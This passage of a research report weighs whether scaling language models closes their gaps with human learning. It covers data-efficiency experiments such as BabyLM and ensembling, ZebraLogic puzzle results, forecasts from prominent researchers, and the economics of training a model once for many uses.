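The calculation assumes that the developer divided computation between parameters and training data in the best ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter. Many small models train on far more text than that because a small model costs less to use. For a model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, the published exponents imply that unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 200, but most of that saving would come from undoing the choice of a small model. If leading models have about 5 trillion parameters and train on about 100 trillion tokens, they are close to the best ratio, and the smaller saving from the original calculation applies to them.

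The formula also compares models at the same loss, which is a poor measure of what people can do. Even the language models of 2022 predicted the next token better than people do, although people could do many things those models could not. So dividing 50,000 by 8.5 and concluding that people are still about 6,000 times more efficient mixes two different measures. The calculation shows how little data a larger version of the same model could save, but it can't place a person's learning on the same curve.

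Finally, the exponents describe one kind of network, trained in one way and mostly on text used only once. A different training method could change them, or could lower the data term for the same number of tokens. The best evidence on how large these changes can be comes from researchers who deliberately limit their training data.

### The BabyLM contests

*Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced BabyLM, a contest for language models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers think a child has encountered roughly 100 million words by age 13. The training texts included transcribed speech and writing suitable for children, and the tests covered grammar and language understanding.

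More than 30 teams entered the BabyLM Challenge in its first year. The best models beat leading large language models on tests of grammar, understanding and generalization. New training techniques and more passes over the text helped most, while methods that imitate how children learn generally brought little improvement. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) lists one such entry, which reordered the sentences by difficulty.

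These results are strong evidence against the idea that a neural network needs trillions of words to learn grammar. The gap between models and children in this ability is small or absent. The results provide much less evidence about the knowledge and reasoning for which people use large models, because the contest barely tests them.

The standard rules now allow ten passes over the text but don't limit computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2025 winner on the standard language tests, trained on 10 million words, learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Such a model can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas an ordinary language model can use only the words before it. Ten passes give a model more exposure to the same text than a child would get, although children also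 hear many phrases repeatedly.

BabyLM also tested whether seeing or interacting helps models learn. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a collection of images with text that the organisers released for the 2024 contest. A later contest let models learn by interacting with another system. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry trained on images beat the organisers' baseline models, and that no interactive entry beat the entries in the main text-only category. This is weak evidence that a shortage of sensory data isn't what holds small models back, because pictures with captions are a poor imitation of a child's experience and the teams may not have found a good way to use them.

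### Fixed data and plenty of computation

The simplest way to get more from a text is to train on it several times. This lowers the loss almost as much as the same amount of new text would, for up to about four passes. After many more passes the model overfits, meaning it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting other text.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, the number of tokens Patel estimates a person takes in by age 18. With the standard method, making more passes over the data or adding parameters eventually led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The Chinchilla formula, by contrast, predicts that a larger model is always better.

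Kim and colleagues increased weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking a model's weights during training, to about 30 times its usual strength for the largest models. Larger models then did better again. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Ensembles of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much data. Kim and colleagues estimate that this figure would rise to 5.17 times with no limit on the number or size of the models, and that stronger weight decay alone would account for 2.29 times.

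The 3.75 figure is more reliable because the larger one depends on extrapolating several curves in a row. The gain is in addition to what the standard method could achieve by adding parameters, so the Chinchilla calculation doesn't limit how much data better training can save. The researchers also had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model one-eighth of the ensemble's size on that text and the original data. The smaller model kept 83% of the improvement.

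Their methods also helped a model that had already had ordinary pre-training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, using repeated passes, smaller batches and an ensemble of eight models. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens. Part of this reduction in data came from correcting poorly tuned settings in the usual method, since smaller batches alone raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5% when training on the 4 billion tokens.

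Later work has made such savings more predictable. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, start from a formula that includes overfitting. For *U* different tokens and *R* passes, it is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*UR*)^β + *P*(*R* − 1)^δ (*N*/*U*^γ)^κ

The last term, the penalty for repetition, is zero for a single pass and grows with more passes, a larger model or less text. With this penalty, unlimited parameters would harm any model that sees its text more than once. On 100 million tokens, the best earlier method reached a loss of 3.35 and then got worse with more computation. Baron and colleagues adjusted weight decay and learning rate to each model's size and number of passes, and added ensembles. Their loss fell to 3.27 with the same computation and below 3.20 with ten times as much, and it kept falling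 with more computation over the range they tested.

A contest called Slowrun, which also allows 100 million tokens and unlimited computation, appears to show a larger saving. *q0* (2026) reports that its starting method, before the paper's own improvements, already matched a reference model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving. The size of the saving depends heavily on the reference model. This model does very badly with 100 million tokens, where its loss is 4.73, and its loss barely falls beyond a billion tokens, so lowering the loss by only 0.08 there counts as saving another 400 million tokens.

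Researchers have also tried to make new training text from existing text. In one method from 2025, a model learns to turn one document into another on a related subject, and researchers add its output to the original text. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that they would have gained from 20 times as much original text. Another group trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid programs before training it on any language. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and did better than a model that started with ten times as many tokens of web text.

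Nobody has shown that these savings multiply when combined, and most of the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. Kim and colleagues predict that their fivefold saving will persist with more data, but they measured it only up to 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times less than a leading model's training text.

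## Judging whether scaling alone closes the gaps

Better training methods can reduce the data a model needs, but companies have mostly relied on scaling. The term can mean only pre-training larger models on more data, or it can also include more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. Whether people think scaling has worked since 2024 depends largely on which definition they use.

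### Size, repeated attempts and longer reasoning

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, tested several kinds of scaling on the same 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle has a row of houses, and the solver has to work out who lives in each one, what they drink, and so on. In one example, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. The clues are:

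- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Someone lives to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in the first house, and the last clue rules out the second. So Eric is in the third house and the cook is in the second. Arnold can't be in the first or third house, so he is the cook. Peter lives in the first house and drinks tea. The photographer isn't in the first house, so Eric must be the photographer, and Peter is the gardener.

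In larger puzzles, the solver often has to make an assumption and later abandon it. Ignoring the clues, there are (*N*!)^*M* ways to fill in a grid with *N* houses and *M* attributes. That is 216 for this example and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses with six attributes. The table groups the puzzles by this number and shows the share that each model solved completely.

| Model | All | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
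|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12.8% | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 24.9% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, any of 128 attempts right | 69.1% | 99.7% | 92.9% | 49.0% | 7.0% |
| o1-preview | 71.4% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% |
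| o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

Making Llama 50 times larger helped a lot on the smaller puzzles and hardly at all on the larger ones.

Repeated attempts helped GPT-4o much more, raising its score to 69.1%, but only when someone who knew the answer picked out the right attempt. A majority vote among 32 attempts gave 38.0%, and 128 attempts did no better. Asking GPT-4o to check its own answer gave 33.0%. Lin and colleagues therefore treat 69.1% as a theoretical limit, but it is more achievable than that suggests, because only one grid satisfies all the clues and a simple program could check each attempt against them.

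Longer reasoning worked best on the hardest puzzles. o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o wrote about 540 per attempt. Over 128 attempts, GPT-4o used about 13 times as many tokens as o1-preview but solved fewer than half as many of the hardest puzzles. Many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt if a puzzle takes thousands of tokens of trial and error.

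This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because OpenAI also trained o1-preview by reinforcement learning to use it. o1's score is also slightly inflated, since the researchers ran it three times and took the best result. On puzzles where a standard solver had to backtrack from more than 30 contradictions, o1-preview's reasoning stopped getting longer as the puzzles got harder.

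Later models do much better. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 94.2% for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The Llama model that scored 32.6% has far more parameters, so something other than size must explain most of the difference.

Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (*From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, 2026) made 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. Four models with 20 to 30 billion parameters solved between 0% and 1.25% of them without help. The researchers then had each model translate the clues into instructions for an ordinary solver, which reported if the instructions had no solution or more than one. With this help, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of the puzzles, up from 0%.

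gpt-oss-20b hit the limit of about 30,000 tokens on every unaided attempt, so its score of 0% doesn't show that it would have failed with a higher limit. The limit on the original puzzles was even tighter, at 4,096 tokens, which is fewer than o1-preview used on average. Under that limit, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 35.5% and the ordinary version 70.9%. The reasoning version probably ran out of tokens, though Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning confused it.

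### How ability grows with size

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of size in five reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add numbers, find the item at a given position in a list, tell whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, and check whether brackets are properly nested. The lists and strings had up to 500 items, with 100 problems at each length.

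The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with the length *n*:

*p*(*n*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) *e*^(−*n*/*ν*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance of success as the length approaches zero, and *p*∞ is the chance it falls to as problems get longer, such as the chance of guessing correctly. The scale *ν* measures how long a problem the model can handle. If *p*₀ is 100% and *p*∞ is 0%, the model solves 37% of problems of length *ν*.

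For addition, *ν* rose from about 26 in the smallest model to 364 in the largest, a 14-fold increase for 47 times as many parameters. The researchers assumed that *ν* grows as a power of the number of parameters and estimated the exponent. The table gives their estimates at the recommended sampling setting, using whichever version of the formula predicted the results better. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

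| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Effect of doubling the parameters on *ν* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.85 | 1.61 times |
| Finding an item | 0.52 | 0.19 to 0.86 | 1.43 times |
| Odd or even | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.57 | 1.19 times |
| Brackets | 0.07 | −0.17 to 0.30 | 1.05 times |

Laber and colleagues conclude that ability grows less than proportionally with size, which they say calls "the naïve scaling approach" into question. The addition results alone would be a weak reason for pessimism about scaling, because an exponent of 0.69 means that a model with ten times the parameters can handle problems nearly five times as long. The results for the last two tasks are worse for scaling, since their intervals include zero. Size did help with brackets in another way, because on long strings the small models often gave no answer, while the larger ones fell only to the level of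 guessing.

Larger models didn't use fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. The researchers suggest that training rewards correct answers rather than short ones, and that some problems need a minimum number of steps.

DeepSeek's training method may also explain this. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained smaller models on examples generated by DeepSeek-R1 (about 800,000 for the Qwen versions) instead of using reinforcement learning on them. Models that imitate the same teacher will probably produce outputs of similar length, whatever their size. The largest of the five is also built on Llama and the others on Qwen, so size isn't the only difference between them.

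*When2Think* (2026) reports that, on a set of mathematical problems, Olmo 3 models with 32 billion parameters were more accurate and used fewer tokens than those with 7 billion. The lack of any gain in token efficiency among the DeepSeek models may therefore be specific to that family.

### What produced the gains since 2024

The next table applies both senses of scaling to some of the gains in this report.

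| What changed | Test | Score before and after | Scaling in the narrow sense? | Scaling in the wide sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters | ZebraLogic | 12.8% to 32.6% | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reinforcement learning | 2024 mathematics examination | 15.6% to 77.9% | No | Yes |
| OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o1 | ZebraLogic | 31.7% to 81.0% | Probably not | Yes |
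| Qwen3-30B got a solver | The 400 larger zebra puzzles | 0.5% to 46.75% | No | No |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest case of improvement without a larger model, because reinforcement learning raised its reasoning scores without changing its number of parameters. On ARC-AGI-1, scores stayed low through years of larger pre-training and rose quickly once reasoning models arrived. Larger pre-training alone doesn't explain the biggest gains since 2024, but scaling explains most of them if the term also covers reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

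But reinforcement learning may work only because of the pre-training that comes before it. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) using chess, where they could control all the training data. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games played by people, trained them on examples of written-out reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model got a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

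With the same amount of reinforcement learning, the models with better pre-training ended up stronger, and those with more pre-training data also improved faster. But as the total budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning also grew, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, also gained more from reinforcement learning after longer pre-training.

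Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only brings out existing ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that later training cannot bring out an ability the model did not acquire in pre-training. By contrast, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the abilities of the best models no longer depend on the scale of pre-training.

The chess results fit neither view well. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could make the model more likely to choose correct moves that it had almost never made, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. In the larger models, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right barely changed.

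The claim about a ceiling is hard to test, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that a model already achieves occasionally, and defenders of the claim can call any such success a hidden ability. The zebra puzzles provide a rough check. GPT-4o solved 7% of the hardest puzzles when given 128 attempts at each, and o1 solved 42.5%. OpenAI hasn't said whether the two models had the same pre-training, but if they did, o1's training did much more than make GPT-4o's rare successes common.

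New methods are also hard to separate from scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) discusses an estimate that breaks down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. It attributes a 2,700-fold gain to changes whose benefit depends on scale, and about a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. A new method may therefore look useless in a small experiment but greatly improve a large model. The estimate covers the years before reasoning models.

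### What the doubters think is missing

Some of the best-known researchers in the field think that scaling language models won't be enough, but they disagree about why.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the mind has different parts for different jobs and that AI systems should too. He favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with other kinds of program. The magazine R&D World reports that his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins. Small models succeed on zebra puzzles when paired with a solver, which is good evidence for his approach, at least on problems that someone can translate into a solver's language.

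In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus cites Song and colleagues' review of reasoning failures as a reason to look for alternatives to language models. The review also lists remedies, so it supports him less than he suggests.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to what language models learn to predict. Before leaving the company in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He wants one system to predict a compressed description of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel. A second system would plan using these predictions, act, and learn from the consequences. A robot controlled by one of Meta's models of this kind moved objects it had never seen before, but such planning has so far worked only on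 fairly short and specific tasks.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In a podcast interview in November 2025, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants systems to learn mainly from their own experience. His doubts about language models can be consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, his essay often quoted in favour of scaling, though R&D World describes them as a reversal. The essay recommends general methods that make good use of computation, and a system can use such methods without learning from human text.

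Among the critics, François Chollet is closest to those who believe in scaling in the broad sense. He objects that pre-training gives a system skills without teaching it to learn new ones efficiently, but he accepts that reasoning models can do this to some extent.

The doubters disagree about the remedy. Marcus wants to build more structure into AI systems, while Sutton warns in his essay against building in human ideas of how thinking works. Their agreement that something is missing is therefore weak evidence for any particular remedy.

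#### Missing data and missing explanations

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, thinks that models generalise poorly and lack training data for most economically valuable skills. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that he expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion collecting this data. His example is complex data analysis in biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time. Ho plans to sell training data, so he has a financial interest in the forecast.

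The Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt argues, with only about 40% confidence, that models are becoming more specialised, improving at programming and mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, gives him some support. It reports that reinforcement learning on several subjects at once often made the results worse, so the developers trained a separate model for each subject and merged them. But ZebraLogic scores have risen since 2024, which is hard to reconcile with stagnation in simple logic.

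Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models are good at deduction and induction but fail at creative abduction, which means inventing a cause that no text has described. He suggests giving them simulated worlds where they can test what would happen if something were different.

Zahavy's praise for deduction fits the recent mathematical proofs better than it fits ProLong's long chains. Those proofs are weak evidence about abduction, because a proof doesn't have to identify a cause. The ARC-AGI-3 games test abduction better, since GPT-6 Astra had to explain what it saw without instructions. But the games' rules may have combined ideas already familiar to the model, and Zahavy's claim is about new ideas.

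### Those who expect the present course to suffice

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put himself at "basically 70 to 80% there" in 2026 when describing how close he thinks AI is to artificial general intelligence, according to R&D World. He expects it "within the next couple years" and says it will be able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though its abilities will still be uneven. One of his reasons, which matches the chess results, is that better pre-training makes every later stage easier because the model makes fewer mistakes as it learns by trial and error.

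Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He used "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In an interview the following month, he based the date on how quickly models had been improving.

That kind of extrapolation assumes that progress will continue, but not that it will always come from the same source. When larger pre-training began to yield smaller gains, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning drove progress instead. Optimists can take this as a sign that the industry will also find a way around the next obstacle, while doubters can reply that, as they had long argued, progress needed a new idea.

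Recent history also supports the optimists. Transformer gives most of its space to the doubters but finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. However, two of the optimists, Brockman and Amodei, run companies that need investors to believe scaling will keep working.

### The record of predictions

Both sides have made predictions that have since been tested. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses several others that are still open, including two by Patel.

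| Who and when | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | No language model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Failed within about a year |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | Models that can win the ARC-AGI-3 games will still need more actions than people | Failed in September 2026 |
| Marcus, before August 2025 | GPT-5 will be a disappointment | Many users were disappointed |
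| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Failed for the industry as a whole, though Amodei later said it was true within Anthropic |
| Two Anthropic researchers, 2025 | AI agents will reliably do someone's taxes, including chasing invoices, by the end of 2026 | Nearly due |
| Patel, 2025 | Even odds that agents can do this for his business by 2028 | Open |
| Patel, 2025 | Even odds that AI learns on the job as well as a person by 2032 | Open |
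| Brockman, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence within about two years | Open |

Doubters have mostly been wrong about what models would never do. Optimists have mostly been wrong about dates, which counts less against their view because the events they predicted may still happen. Marcus was right about how people would receive GPT-5, but he took that reception as a sign that scaling was fading. It is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it concerned only one model and scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply over the following year.

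In 2012 Marcus wrote that deep learning techniques had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". This was fair at the time, but neural networks have since written long proofs that software has checked. Many of those systems also used a proof checker, so Marcus can still say that the best results came from hybrids of neural networks and symbolic software.

The disagreement about Patel's second bet is mostly about speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gives even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research before then. Mowshowitz would bet against Patel on both dates.

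### Training once and using the skill many times

Patel accepts that models learn inefficiently but argues that this may not matter much commercially. Unlike a trained person, a trained model can be copied any number of times, so a company can spread the huge cost of training it over billions of uses.

Let *T* be the cost of training a model in some skill, *h* the cost of having a person do the task once, and *c* the cost of having the model do it once. Training pays if the number of uses is greater than

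*T* / (*h* − *c*)

Suppose a company spends $10 million training a model to do a task for $1 that a person charges $50 to do. The company breaks even after about 204,000 uses. If the task comes up a million times a year, that takes under three months. If it comes up only a thousand times in total, training alone costs $10,000 per use. If a better method cut the training cost to $100,000, the company would break even after about 2,000 uses. Efficient learning therefore matters most for rare tasks.

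Some inefficiency in training is deliberate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation per use about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training. If the model has enough users, this reduces total computation. Making a model larger doesn't by itself reduce the computation per use, because larger models need more computation for each token, and in Laber and colleagues' test they wrote just as many tokens as smaller ones.

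The main objection is that developers can't train a model in advance for some kinds of work. Ho describes most work as "highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment". Even if a developer can watch an expert do a job well, it is hard to tell whether another way would have worked better or worse, so the developer has nothing to base a reward on. And if an employee's most useful knowledge concerns one firm's clients and habits, the cost of teaching it to a model can't be spread over billions of uses.

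Patel makes much the same point in his 2025 essay. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. A model helping him write an essay may start to adapt to his taste after several paragraphs, but this adaptation disappears when the session ends.

Mowshowitz replies that users can do much more than edit a prompt. They can supply hundreds of thousands of tokens of examples, record why they made a decision, and give the model tools. He also points out that people are expensive to train, and that many jobs consist largely of small tasks that are common and easy to check. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly, which resembles reinforcement learning. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt,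 but these are differences of degree and are shrinking.

The best evidence so far favours the objection. The model Gou and colleagues trained on its own experience improved a lot on the software tasks it had practised but only slightly on new ones. Patel's argument is therefore strong for common tasks that developers can check but weak for knowledge that only one employer needs. How much of the economy depends on each is still a matter of opinion.

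### Results that would count against each position

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Larger pre-training is enough | Larger models without reasoning training still fail on hard problems. Llama 3.1 did so on the hardest zebra puzzles. |
| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are enough (Brockman, Amodei) | Several new generations of models improve only at tasks that a program can check. |
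| Models need other kinds of program (Marcus) | A model without tools stays nearly perfect on new ProLong problems well beyond depth 22. |
| Models need to predict the world in a different way (LeCun) | A language model plans physical actions in new surroundings as well as LeCun's systems do, after the same amount of experience. |
| Models generalise or acquire skills too poorly (Sutskever, Chollet) | A model trained by present methods learns an unfamiliar kind of skill from as little experience as a person needs. |
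| Models must keep learning from their own experience (Sutton) | A model with fixed weights and written notes improves at a job over several months as fast as a new employee. |
| Models need more data for each field (Ho) | Success at biological data analysis rises far above 30% without new training data from that field. |
| Models can't invent explanations (Zahavy) | A model proposes a cause that nobody had described, and experiments confirm it. |
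| Inefficient training can still pay (Patel) | Preparing models for common tasks remains more expensive than employing people. |

A model's success with a solver or proof checker wouldn't settle the argument between Marcus and Brockman, because Marcus would call the system a hybrid and Brockman could say that a scaled-up model had learned to use a tool.

Interpreting the results of other tests requires knowing what a model was trained on, which the leading companies don't publish. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. This would be strong evidence against Sutskever's view if OpenAI could show that the model hadn't been trained on similar games.
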